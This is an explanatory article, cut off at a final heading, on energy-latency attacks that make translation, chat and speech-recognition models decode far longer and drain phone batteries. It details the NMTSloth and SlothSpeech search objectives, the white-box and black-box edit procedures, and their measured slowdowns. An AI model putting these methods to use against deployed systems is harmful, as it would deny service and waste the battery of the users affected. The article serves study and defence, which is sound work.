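# Battery Drain on Phones from Inputs Crafted to Make Neural Models Work Longer

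## Why does the same app use more energy on some inputs than on others?

A phone can translate a sentence, transcribe a voice message or answer a question with a neural network that runs on the phone itself, and every request uses battery charge. The amount depends on the model, the phone and the input. Even two sentences of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. Someone who understands why can write a crafted input, which is an input altered on purpose to make the model do more work. Using such inputs is an energy-latency attack, the researchers' term for any attack that raises the energy or time a model needs, whether or not its answer changes.

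### Reading once, writing step by step

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. The tokeniser has a fixed list of pieces, so a common word usually becomes one token and a rare word several. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which makes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one wrong letter. A string of the same length, sixteen characters, with a slash after every letter makes sixteen tokens.

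A typical translation model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder runs once per sentence, processing all the source tokens together and turning them into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. In each decoding step, it uses the encoder's numbers and the tokens it has already produced to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then outputs one more token. Many translation systems use beam search, which keeps several candidate translations going at once, usually four to ten according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). Each step then takes more computation, but the decoder still extends the translations one token at a time. Most chat models have no separate encoder, but they also process the whole prompt first and then write their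 answer token by token.

The loop stops when the model selects a special end token from the decoder's vocabulary. The timing depends on the probabilities at each step and isn't fixed in advance by the number of source words. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) shows that the translation with the highest overall probability is often very short or even empty, because translation models use the same end token for sentences of every length, and its frequency in the training text makes it a likely candidate at any point. A crafted input exploits the opposite failure, in which the end token arrives far too late.

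The second way to stop is an output cap, a maximum number of decoding steps after which generation ends. Hugging Face's *Text generation*, the guide to a widely used software library, gives a default of 20 tokens unless the model's own settings specify another limit, and recommends that developers set the number themselves. Developers can also tie the cap to the input. In *The IWSLT 2021 BUT Speech Translation Systems* (2021), the maximum output length is 1.2 times the input length, a ratio the developers chose because it gave the best results on their test data. The type of cap matters to an attacker because a ten-token sentence can run to 12 steps under that rule, but to 200 under a flat cap of 200.

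A basic image classifier passes every photograph of a given size through the same layers once and outputs one label, so a photograph of a cat takes about as much energy to process as one of a bridge. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish this fixed amount of computation from input-adaptive execution, where the content of the input determines how much computation follows. Translation, speech recognition and chat are all input-adaptive.

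### Power, time and charge

Energy is power multiplied by time. A device that draws one watt for one second uses one joule. For a model that takes *n* decoding steps, a fair approximation is:

time ≈ reading time + *n* × time per step

energy ≈ reading energy + *n* × power × time per step

Running time and energy use both increase with the number of steps, so a delayed end token makes the user wait longer and drains more of the battery. As an illustration with round numbers, a phone might draw 9 watts and need 0.05 seconds per step. Twenty steps would then take 1 second and use 9 joules, while 400 steps would take 20 seconds and use 180 joules.

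Power stays high throughout because every step is heavy, and a useless token takes as much energy as a useful one. *MNN-AECS* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which measured chat models on phones, estimates that one token can require one to three gigabytes of memory traffic, since the processor has to fetch the model's stored values again for each step. Later steps use somewhat more energy than early ones because the model has to process a longer text, but Gu and colleagues still treat the total as linear in the number of steps. Heat can also affect the total. A processor that slows down to avoid overheating (thermal throttling) draws less power but runs for longer, and when this happened in the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, total energy went up.

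Phone makers state battery capacity in milliampere-hours, a measure of charge. Multiplying the charge by the voltage gives the energy. A 3,500 mAh battery at an assumed 3.85 volts holds about 13.5 watt-hours, or 48.5 kilojoules, so one percent of it is about 485 joules. A phone drawing 9 watts uses one percent in 54 seconds.

The assumed voltage can be checked because Huang and colleagues published both charge and energy for three phones. Each phone ran twenty conversations on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model. The last two columns below come from dividing their figures.

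| Phone | Charge used | Share of battery | Energy | Power | Implied voltage | Implied running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi 15 Pro | 386 mAh | 6% | 6,031 J | 9.9 W | 4.3 V | 10 min |
| Huawei Mate 40 Pro | 717 mAh | 16% | 10,438 J | 8.7 W | 4.0 V | 20 min |
| iPhone 12 | 708 mAh | 25% | 10,379 J | 7.9 W | 4.1 V | 22 min |

A battery's voltage is highest when it is full and falls as it empties, so values above 3.85 volts are expected. At the implied voltages, one percent of a 3,500 mAh battery would be roughly 510 to 545 joules. Using 485 joules therefore overstates the percentage of battery drained by a relative 5 to 13 percent, which is acceptable for the estimates here. Huang and colleagues also write that the conversations took less than 15 minutes, which fits the running time on the Xiaomi but not on the other two phones.

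For ordinary chat, energy use follows the length of the output very closely. On the Xiaomi, Huang and colleagues found that decoding used 16 to 26 times as much energy as reading the prompt, partly because answers were about three and a half times as long as prompts and partly because decoding is slower per token. *EnerInfer* (2026), which tested a high-end phone, a laptop and a development board, found reading 15 to 25 times as fast as decoding. *The Cost of Context* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a processor can work on all the prompt's tokens in parallel, at high power but briefly, whereas it has to produce output tokens one after another, at lower power but for many steps. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found a similar pattern on data-centre graphics processors, where energy rose linearly with output length and reading the prompt contributed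 a negligible share.

*How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) reports phone measurements in which reading used three to six times as much energy per token as writing on a small Llama model and two Qwen models, though a Gemma model showed the reverse. Phone software often cannot process a prompt fully in parallel, and some of the start-up work is the same for any prompt length, so short prompts use more energy per token. This need not contradict the totals above, since a long answer can still use more energy overall than the prompt. The per-token difference does matter for translation, where the output is normally about as long as the input.

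Suppose a model translates a 20-token sentence into 20 tokens, using four units of energy to read each input token and one to write each output token. The translation uses 100 units, 80 of them for reading. If a crafted version of the sentence stretches the output to 200 tokens, the total rises to 280. The number of decoding steps has grown tenfold, but the amplification factor for energy (the energy used on a crafted input divided by the energy used on a comparable ordinary one) is only 2.8. If reading used almost no energy, the factor would be close to ten. These per-token figures come from chat models, and a translator with a separate encoder may behave differently, but counting extra decoding steps still does not measure extra energy.

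### An attack on availability

Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and results are correct) and availability (the system responds when needed). Most research on deceiving neural networks concerns integrity, for instance by altering a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. Energy-latency attacks target availability, and both *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, classify them that way. The model's answer may still be good, so, as Gu and colleagues point out, a monitor that checks only the quality of answers may miss the attack.

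The familiar way to make a server unavailable is to flood it with requests until it runs out of resources such as bandwidth and connections. Operators defend against this by limiting how many requests they accept and how large each may be. A crafted input passes these limits because it is a single request of ordinary size, and the extra work arises inside the model. Gu and colleagues compare it to an older attack on conventional software, in which an attacker picks a text that sends a pattern-matching routine down its slowest path. On a phone, a local model usually serves one person and handles one request at a time, so the extra work delays the person who submitted the text and drains their battery, rather than shutting out other users.

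### From hidden animations to sponge examples

Attacks on batteries are older than neural networks on phones. In 1999 Stajano and Anderson, in *The Resurrecting Duckling*, described how a malicious user could interact with a small wireless device in a seemingly legitimate way, just to drain its battery. They called this "sleep deprivation torture" because such devices save energy by sleeping most of the time. They also noted that draining a battery is more attractive to an attacker than keeping a processor busy, because a device with an empty battery stays dead after the attacker leaves.

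In 2004, Martin, Hsiao and colleagues tested this on a laptop and handheld computers in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Battery-powered Mobile Computers*. One of their attacks needed no malicious program, only an animated image made of identical frames, which looked like a still picture while the computer kept redrawing it. The image raised the laptop's power draw from 10.2 to 18.4 watts and a handheld's from 0.43 to 1.15 watts. The team judged this the hardest of their attacks to defend against, because the software is legitimate and only the data is harmful. Crafted inputs for neural models are also harmful data run by legitimate software.

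They also estimated that an attacker who kept a handheld permanently awake could cut its battery life by a factor of 30 to 280. The upper end seems too high, because their own formula gives about 27 to 140 with the usage figure they cite (the device is active 0.35 percent of the time). Most of the estimated reduction comes from preventing sleep, so the estimate does not apply to a phone that is already awake and in use.

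In *Energy Attacks on Mobile Devices*, Kundu, Lin and Hammond (2017) used a web page with a malicious script to empty a fully charged Samsung phone in 164 minutes. The conditions favoured the attack, because the experimenters kept the screen on throughout and a malicious app reopened the page whenever it closed. Turning the screen to full brightness, with no script, emptied the same phone in 204 minutes.

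In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues, including Ross Anderson, who had helped name the sleep deprivation attack two decades earlier, applied the idea to neural networks. They called their inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. On some language models, these inputs raised energy use and delay about thirtyfold. To their knowledge, this was the first attack on the availability of a machine-learning component. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues credit them with opening the field, but their own survey lists two other attacks from 2020 that made image networks do extra work, so if Shumailov and colleagues were first, it was by months at most. In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) then crafted inputs specifically to lengthen a translation model's output.

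Shumailov and colleagues treat energy as power multiplied by time, and an attacker can increase either one. Longer output takes more time because it adds decoding steps. Denser computation increases the work within each step. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network reduces that saving, even if the output doesn't get longer.

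## How can one changed character multiply a translator's work?

NMTSloth, a method Chen and colleagues published in 2022, lengthens a translation by changing one to three characters or words in an ordinary sentence. They tested it on three public translators: Google's T5, a model from the research institute AllenAI, and one from Helsinki-NLP, a group at the University of Helsinki. A single edit multiplied the average number of decoding steps by 1.2 to 28. The increase depended on how far a model's output cap exceeded the length of a normal translation and how easily a small edit delayed the end token.

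Shumailov and colleagues had already attacked a translator in 2020. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on a different type of network, reports that one of their inputs slowed a commercial translation service from about one millisecond to several seconds. To find such inputs, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe it, the attacker measures the time or energy that many candidate texts take, then combines the most effective ones into new candidates. The resulting text can be gibberish. In 2021, a team that shared members with Chen's proposed TransSlowDown, which made small edits to ordinary sentences to lengthen their translations. NMTSloth develops this approach more fully.

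### From seed input to crafted input

The search starts from a seed input *x*, which is an ordinary sentence, and looks for the edit *δ* that solves this problem:

maximise steps(*x* + *δ*), subject to size(*δ*) ≤ *ε*

The budget *ε* is the number of edits allowed, and Chen and colleagues set it to one, two or three. The number of steps is an awkward thing to maximise directly, because it is a whole number that gives no hint of which word to change. NMTSloth therefore works with a score built from the model's probabilities, which change smoothly:

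*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ [*pᵢ*(end) + *pᵢ*(*oᵢ*)]

Here *n* is the number of decoding steps for the current sentence, *pᵢ*(end) is the probability of the end token at step *i*, and *oᵢ* is the most probable token at that step. The goal of the search is to make *f* small.

Suppose a translation takes three steps, the last of which produces the end token. Over those steps, the end token's probabilities are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.90, and the highest token probabilities are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90. The score is (0.81 + 0.74 + 1.80) / 3, or about 1.12. If an edit lowers the end token's probability at the third step to 0.30 and another word becomes the most probable, at 0.35, the score falls to about 0.73. The model then outputs that word and must continue translating.

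The first term of the score favors a less probable end token, which tends to arrive later. The second favors lower confidence in the model's current words, because every output token influences what follows. The usual translation soon forms a complete sentence, which makes the end token likely, and lowering the model's confidence pushes the output away from that translation. Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMEffiChecker*, an extension of NMTSloth to nine models, by removing the second term. The crafted inputs became weaker in 20 of 27 comparisons, and the increase in steps fell by 18 percent on average. For single-token edits, the Helsinki model's factor dropped from 28 to 17, while T5's dropped only from 4.1 to 3.9. On AllenAI's model, the simpler score worked slightly better. The second term helps in most cases, but the method relies mainly on delaying the end token.

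The next task is to find the word to change. Inside the model each input token is a list of numbers, called its embedding, and software can calculate how fast *f* would change if any one of those numbers moved a little. These rates of change are the gradient. NMTSloth adds them up for each input token *k*:

*g*(*k*) = Σⱼ ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*e*(*k*, *j*)

where *e*(*k*, *j*) is the *j*th number in the embedding of token *k*. The search then edits the token with the most influence on the score. The sum is a rough guide, since positive and negative rates can cancel each other, but it only has to narrow the search. Because the calculation requires the model's internal values, the attack is white-box. (A black-box attack requires only the model's outputs.)

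NMTSloth makes three kinds of edit, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with the sentence "Do you know who Rie Miyazawa is?" A character edit inserts one character into the chosen word. They allow every letter and digit at every position, so a word of *l* letters has (*l* + 1) × *C* variants, where *C* is the number of permitted characters. With 26 letters and ten digits, the eight letters of "Miyazawa" give 9 × 36 = 324 variants. Their own example, "Miya-zawa", adds a hyphen, so the actual character set must be wider than the one they describe.

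A token edit replaces the chosen token with any other from the vocabulary, as in "Do Hello know who Rie Miyazawa is?" The vocabularies hold between 32,100 and 65,001 tokens, too many to try one by one, so NMTSloth uses the gradient to predict the effect of each replacement:

*I*(old → new) = Σⱼ [*Eⱼ*(new) − *Eⱼ*(old)] × ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*e*(*k*, *j*)

*Eⱼ* is the *j*th number in a token's embedding, so *I* is the predicted change in *f*. The published rule picks the token with the largest *I*, but the search has to lower *f*, so it should pick the token with the most negative *I*. The printed formula is probably missing a minus sign.

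A structure edit also replaces one word, but is meant to keep the sentence's grammatical structure. NMTSloth parses the sentence into a tree of phrases, then uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to find a substitute that leaves the tree unchanged. The result is not always grammatical. In one example from Feng and colleagues, "pickier about their partners" becomes "pickier because their partners".

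Finally, NMTSloth translates all the candidates and keeps the one with the longest output. Measuring output length directly makes up for the approximations in the earlier steps. If two or three edits are allowed, NMTSloth repeats the procedure on the edited sentence. An attacker can do all of this in advance, and on the team's server, crafting one input took 16 to 19 seconds on average with a single edit and up to 106 seconds with three.

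### How much room the output caps leave

A delayed end token does little harm if the output cap stops the model soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the settings of 1,455 translation models on Hugging Face. They obtained 1,438 configuration files, of which 1,400 set an output cap. The caps ranged from 20 to 1,024 tokens, but 1,370 (98 percent) were between 500 and 600. No file set a time limit, which the team says is because a sensible limit depends on the hardware.

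Normal translations are much shorter than such caps. Chen and colleagues measured reference translations in a collection of United Nations documents. In the five language pairs they report, the median length was between 24 and 42, and the longest translation had a length of 180. A cap of 512, the usual value for Helsinki's models, is 12 to 21 times those medians. Developers choose high caps to stop a model that would otherwise never finish, but on ordinary sentences the model produces its end token long before reaching the cap. Chen and colleagues argue that lower caps would cut off legitimate translations.

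Their opening example shows how much the spare room can slow a translation. They sent a German sentence to Helsinki's German-to-English model through Hugging Face's online service and got a translation in 0.876 seconds. Then they inserted the letter "b" into one word, which they print as "Genäckstück" (presumably *Gepäckstück*, a piece of luggage). The translation took 20.382 seconds, about 23 times as long. If it ran to the cap of 512 tokens, each token took about 0.04 seconds. At that rate, the original translation had about 22 tokens, which is plausible for one sentence.

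### Three translators on a server

A paper's opening example is likely to be a striking one. For the systematic test, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 seed inputs at random for each translator and ran the models on a server, once on its main processor (CPU) and once on a graphics processor (GPU). The table converts the percentage increases they report into amplification factors, so an increase of 100 percent becomes a factor of 2. All values are averages for a single edit.

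| Translator | Edit | Steps | Time (CPU) | Energy (CPU) | Energy (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | character | 6.6 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Helsinki | token | 28.0 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 16.3 |
| Helsinki | structure | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| AllenAI | character | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| AllenAI | token | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| AllenAI | structure | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| T5 | character | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
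| T5 | token | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| T5 | structure | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, changing one character or token increases running time by 85 to 3,153 percent. The upper figure comes from token edits on the Helsinki model. The lower figure leaves out weaker results in the team's own data, such as a 27 percent increase from a character edit on AllenAI's model. Inserting a character, the least conspicuous edit, made the Helsinki model use about nine times as much CPU energy and T5 about three times as much. The factors of around 30 come from replacing a whole token, which can produce phrases a reader would notice at once, such as "Do Hello know".

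Energy use rose roughly with the number of steps. On the CPU, it usually rose somewhat more than the step count, which fits the fact that later steps process a longer text. On the GPU, the Helsinki model used only 16 times the energy for 28 times the steps. Estimating energy from the step count can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low.

More edits strengthened the attack where the number of steps could still rise. With three token edits, the Helsinki model took 40 times as many steps. T5's multiple rose from 4.1 to 4.3 with the second edit and did not rise with the third. Changing the number of candidate translations in beam search from one to five made little difference, although the attack worked slightly better with one.

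An average also does not show how often an attack works. Chen and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the extra steps exceeded a threshold based on the natural variation among seed inputs of the same length. On the Helsinki model, at a strict setting, 98 percent of character insertions succeeded but only 76 percent of token replacements did, though the replacements that worked did far more damage. At a milder setting, the success rate averaged 69 percent over all the tests. The team justifies that threshold with the rule that 99.73 percent of ordinary cases lie within three standard deviations, but the percentage does not apply because their formula uses the mean squared error, a squared quantity.

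Chen and colleagues suggest that an honest typing mistake could have the same effect, since a single wrong character is common in hurried typing. But their comparison tests suggest that this doesn't happen often. One of the four older methods they tested, SynError, adds swapped letters, random letters and keyboard slips to make translations worse. It raised the average number of steps by 19 percent on the Helsinki model, 2 percent on T5 and 0.4 percent on AllenAI's. Feng and colleagues report that the worst SynError input made the Helsinki model take almost eleven times as many steps, so rare accidents do happen. But the large averages come from searching through hundreds of variants for the bad one.

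### Why the Helsinki model suffered most

The output cap puts a hard limit on the number of steps, so for any sentence

highest possible step factor = output cap / ordinary output length

Chen and colleagues list an output cap of 512 tokens for the Helsinki model and 200 for the other two. A 20-token translation can therefore grow at most tenfold in those two models and almost 26-fold in the Helsinki model.

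Its ordinary outputs also seem to have been short, since an average factor of 40 under a cap of 512 tokens is possible only if the normal translations were typically about 13 tokens or fewer. The languages may be part of the reason, but the paper is inconsistent about them. In the text, the Helsinki model translates English into Chinese and T5 translates English into German, while the table of models reverses the two.

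In the extension, Feng and colleagues publish the highest increase for each model as well as the average, so readers can check whether the outputs reached the caps. The Helsinki model's highest factor is exactly 128, because a translation of four tokens grew to the full 512. Other high values for the same model equal 512 divided by 5, 6, 8 and 16. Gu and colleagues caution that most studies of this kind find inputs that take a lot of computation without showing that no worse input exists. In these cases no input could be worse, at least in the number of steps, because the output had already reached the cap.

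The same arithmetic works for the five other translators in the extension. The average column below is for one token edit with white-box access. The highest factor is the largest that any attack method reached with up to three edits, and the last column gives whole numbers of steps that fit that factor.

| Translator | Listed cap | Average step factor | Highest step factor | Steps that fit the highest factor |
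|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 512 | 28.0 | 128 | 4 → 512 |
| MarianMT | 512 | 3.3 | 64 | 8 → 512 |
| U-DL (built on T5) | 200 | 7.0 | 50 | 4 → 200 |
| T5 | 200 | 4.1 | 19.2 | 6 → 115 |
| FairSeq | 200 | 1.3 | 14.3 | 14 → 200 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 1.2 | 13.3 | 15 → 200 |

A high cap alone does not produce a high average. MarianMT has the same cap as the Helsinki model, yet editing one token lengthened its output only 3.3-fold. A cap of 200 also doesn't explain why AllenAI's model held up so well, since U-DL has the same cap and its output grew sevenfold. Crafted inputs did drive AllenAI's model to 200 steps in the worst cases, but on most sentences it still produced its end token in reasonable time. The cap limits how bad the worst case can be, but how often an edit reaches that limit depends on the model, and neither paper isolates the property responsible.

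T5 is the exception, because its highest factors fit neither the cap of 200 listed for the tests nor the 300 that appears for the same model in the audit. They equal 115 divided by 6, 11 and 13, and the comparison methods give 115 divided by 17 and 22. These five matches suggest that the actual runs were limited to 115 steps. That would also explain why a third edit gained nothing on T5, since many of its outputs may already have been at the limit.

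### Attacking without access to the model

NMTSloth needs the gradient, which an attacker can calculate for a published model but not for one that a company keeps to itself. Feng and colleagues added a black-box version that needs only the length of the output. It deletes one token of the sentence at a time, runs the model on each shortened sentence and records the output length *O*(*k*) without token *k*. The token to edit is the one with the largest value of

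*γ*(*k*) = |*O*(*k*) − *O*|

where *O* is the output length for the full sentence. If deleting a word changes the length a lot, the word evidently matters to when the model stops. The character and structure edits then work as before. For token edits the attacker draws random replacements from the vocabulary, tries them and keeps the one with the longest output.

This cruder search worked about as well as the one guided by the gradient. On the Helsinki model, changing one token multiplied the average number of steps by 26.6 with black-box access and 28.0 with white-box access. Changing one character multiplied it by 10.1 with black-box access and 6.6 with white-box access. The black-box search was also no slower, taking 10 to 22 seconds to craft each input with a single edit. Keeping a model's internal values secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker can query the model freely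 and see its output.

The averages and the extremes differ widely for T5, the model that the same group ran on a phone. The factors are for a single edit, measured on the server.

| Access and edit | Average steps | Highest steps | Average energy (CPU) | Highest energy (CPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, character | 2.7 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 18.5 |
| White-box, token | 4.1 | 19.2 | 4.5 | 25.4 |
| White-box, structure | 1.8 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 13.7 |
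| Black-box, character | 3.3 | 19.2 | 3.8 | 26.0 |
| Black-box, token | 4.2 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 26.7 |
| Black-box, structure | 3.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 13.6 |

Two or three edits raise the highest CPU energy factor only to 27. Both papers report a factor of more than 30 for T5 on a phone, which is higher than any of the server results for T5.

The white-box results for Helsinki, AllenAI and T5 are identical to the second decimal place in both papers, even for the GPU, although the first paper lists an Nvidia 1080 Ti and the second an Nvidia A4500. Feng and colleagues evidently reused the old numbers, so their paper does not independently confirm them. Its new evidence is the black-box tests and the six additional models. The summary figures also vary within the paper. The abstract gives average increases of 325 to 3,244 percent in response time, while the results section gives 100 to 776 percent for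 the six translators' running time on the CPU, so the figures for individual models are safer to use.

Among the additional models, Flan-T5 and LaMini-GPT completed sentences and CodeGen wrote short programs instead of translating. Editing one token multiplied Flan-T5's steps by 13 on average. LaMini-GPT's step count rose less than fivefold while its running time rose 26-fold, probably because of how the steps were counted. Models without a separate encoder return the prompt with the answer, so including the prompt in the count would hide much of the answer's growth.

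Feng and colleagues also tried the black-box method on GPT-3.5, a commercial chat model from OpenAI, by asking it to complete 500 unfinished passages. Changing one character increased the number of output tokens by 26 percent and the response time by 20 percent. Replacing one token increased them by 177 and 157 percent, and a structure edit by 91 and 66 percent. Output length thus grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.8, which is modest compared with the Helsinki model's increase. Part of the growth may be legitimate, because a passage with a different word in it can call for a longer continuation, whereas a translation should stay about as long as its source.

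Feng and colleagues repeated the audit of output caps for a broader set of 20,543 text-generating models. Only 14,266 of the configuration files set a cap. The caps ranged from 8 to 16,896, and most exceeded 300. Again, no file contained a time limit.

### Translation models since then

All these measurements date from 2021 to 2024 and, apart from the test on GPT-3.5, concern small models. The Helsinki model is a 298-megabyte file, or about 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) at four bytes each. The best translators are now far larger and often general-purpose. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the leading systems for English to Swedish include Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the smallest system near the top with a stated size has 7 billion parameters. Older dedicated translators are still much easier to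 fit on a phone, so the results from 2022 remain relevant there, but they do not predict how a large language model would respond to the same edits.

*NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) describes a search for a single word that makes a translator leave a chosen sentence out of its translation. The paper tested the attack on Marian translation models and mBART50, a multilingual translator, and it succeeded less often when the sentence was long. Unlike NMTSloth, the attack reduces the translator's work, because a translation with a sentence missing takes fewer steps.

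Work on delaying the end token has continued mostly outside translation. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that NMTSloth's objective applies to any language model with a decoder, and they describe a later attack on models that answer questions about images. It lowers the end token's probability in the same way and also tries to make all tokens equally probable, which is a stronger form of the second term in NMTSloth's score. Gu and colleagues describe how this work extends to software agents and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They cite a report that one harmless-looking prompt made a reasoning model generate tens of thousands of tokens. Another adaptation alters recordings to attack speech recognition.

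## Can altered sound or text do the same to voice systems?

An altered recording can make a speech recogniser work longer if the recogniser stops only when it produces an end token. *A Comparison of Label-Synchronous and Frame-Synchronous End-to-End Models for Speech Recognition* (2020) distinguishes models of this kind, which output one token per step as translation models do, from models that process the recording in short slices, called frames, and stop after the last one.

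CTC (connectionist temporal classification) is a common frame-by-frame method. A CTC model gives every frame a label, which is often a blank, then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. Ten seconds of audio always produce the same number of labels, so altering the sound can change the labels but can't make the model work longer. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), a survey, puts RNN-T, another widely used method, in the same group. An RNN-T can output several tokens for one frame, so its work varies more, but it also stops when the audio ends.

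Apple devices can run both kinds of recogniser. *Conformer-Based Speech Recognition On Extreme Edge-Computing Devices* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a CTC recogniser running on an iPhone XR and an Apple Watch. Most of the computation was in the encoder, and the watch took 0.19 seconds to process each second of speech. *WhisperKit* (Durmus, Okan and colleagues, 2025) adapts OpenAI's Whisper for Apple devices. Whisper is exposed to the attack because it stops only when it produces an end token.

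### SlothSpeech

*SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack of this kind on speech recognition. The team included Chen and Liu, who had worked on NMTSloth. A recording is easier to alter than a sentence because it is a long list of numbers (samples), and the attacker can change each one slightly. The gradient shows whether to raise or lower each number, so the attacker doesn't have to try hundreds of spellings.

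SlothSpeech looks for an alteration *δ* to the recording *x* that makes this sum small:

size(*δ*) + *c* × [(1/*n*) × Σᵢ *lᵢ*(end) − *qₙ*]

Here *lᵢ*(end) is the end token's likelihood at step *i*, and *qₙ* is the probability of the second most likely token at the last step. The end token is the most likely token at that step, so the attack lowers its likelihood there and raises *qₙ*. The published formula adds *qₙ* instead of subtracting it, which would lower *qₙ*. The text describes the opposite aim, so the formula probably lacks a minus sign.

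The problem statement puts a fixed limit on the size of the alteration to keep it inaudible, but the optimisation only adds that size to the sum, which penalises louder alterations without ruling them out. Haque and colleagues measured size both by the combined change over all samples (the L2 norm) and by the largest change to any one sample (the L∞ norm). They set *c* to 1, adjusted each recording over 100 rounds and kept the version with the longest transcript. The alterations were mostly about as large as the random noise used for comparison. They report no listening test, so the paper doesn't establish that people wouldn't notice the alterations.

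The researchers attacked three recognisers, Speech2Text, Speech2Text2 and Whisper, with recordings from three public collections. They capped output at 1,001 tokens, but lowered the cap to about 500 for Speech2Text2 on two collections because longer runs overloaded the graphics processor. The table gives averages for the L2 version, with factors calculated from the published values.

| Recogniser | Recordings | Tokens | Time (ms) | Token factor | Time factor |
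|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | LibriSpeech | 22 → 1,001 | 218 → 8,722 | 45 | 40 |
| Speech2Text | OpenSLR | 91 → 1,001 | 932 → 8,767 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Speech2Text | VCTK | 22 → 1,001 | 242 → 10,091 | 45 | 42 |
| Speech2Text2 | LibriSpeech | 24 → 153 | 567 → 10,722 | 6.3 | 19 |
| Speech2Text2 | OpenSLR | 24 → 316 | 893 → 16,101 | 13 | 18 |
| Speech2Text2 | VCTK | 18 → 261 | 720 → 12,704 | 14 | 18 |
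| Whisper | LibriSpeech | 23 → 43 | 376 → 637 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Whisper | OpenSLR | 22 → 37 | 376 → 600 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Whisper | VCTK | 18 → 32 | 308 → 499 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

On Speech2Text, every crafted recording in these tests reached the cap. The factor is lower on OpenSLR only because some unaltered recordings also reached the cap, which raised the average for unaltered recordings. On Whisper, the same procedure did not double the transcript's length.

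The times for Speech2Text2 are less reliable. On LibriSpeech, the L∞ version produced 430 tokens on average and the L2 version 153, yet both took 10.7 seconds. The times for the other two models fit the formula for running time. On LibriSpeech, each extra token added about 9 milliseconds for Speech2Text and about 13 for Whisper.

Haque and colleagues name battery drain as a possible aim of the attack, but they measured token counts and running times, not energy use, and ran no tests on phones. They also had white-box access throughout, and they report no test of whether a recording crafted for one recogniser slows another.

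### Why did Whisper's transcripts grow so little?

The paper doesn't explain this, so any explanation is conjecture. One possible reason is that Whisper caps output below the 1,001 tokens set for the runs. The longest crafted transcript had 441 tokens, just under the default maximum of 448 listed in CRAN's *Package {whisper}*, the documentation for a version in the programming language R. The actual limit was therefore probably near 448. But the average was 43 tokens, far below either number, so most crafted recordings failed to delay the end token for long.

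Whisper's training may matter more. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced the model, OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of labelled audio, one of the largest such collections at the time. Learning from such varied recordings may make a model harder to disturb with slight noise. The attack may also have been too weak. A hundred rounds with one fixed value of *c* may be enough for Speech2Text but too few for Whisper, and the 441-token transcript shows that a much longer delay was possible for at least one recording.

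Whisper's decoder draws on the audio through 640 small components called attention heads. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that interventions on a single one of them suppressed repetition by 78 percent on 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself. If so few components control repetition, small changes to the sound might often fail to affect them. An attack aimed at those components might do better, but SlothSpeech's loss does not target them.

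Later work gives little reason to treat Whisper as safe. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested several versions of Whisper on 1,440 clips that repeated a sound unit a known number of times. At the 95th percentile, large-v3 produced exactly as many repeats as the clip contained. Turbo, which has four decoder layers instead of 32, produced 18 times as many, and two versions retrained for Malay produced 55 and 73 times as many. A result for one version of Whisper evidently does not carry over to the next, and turbo is the model that Durmus and colleagues chose for Apple devices. None of these clips came from an attacker. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) likewise reports signs of looping in Whisper-small on ordinary recordings of 2.4 seconds.

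Some newer recognisers pass the encoded audio to a full language model. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) silenced parts of recordings and counted the words that nine recognisers added. Whisper added 51,797 words, 86 percent of them in repetition loops. Recognisers with a language model as decoder added far fewer and rarely looped, except those that compressed the audio heavily before passing it on. The comparison shows which designs tend to loop by accident, but it did not test them on audio crafted to delay the end token.

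### The fixed cost of listening

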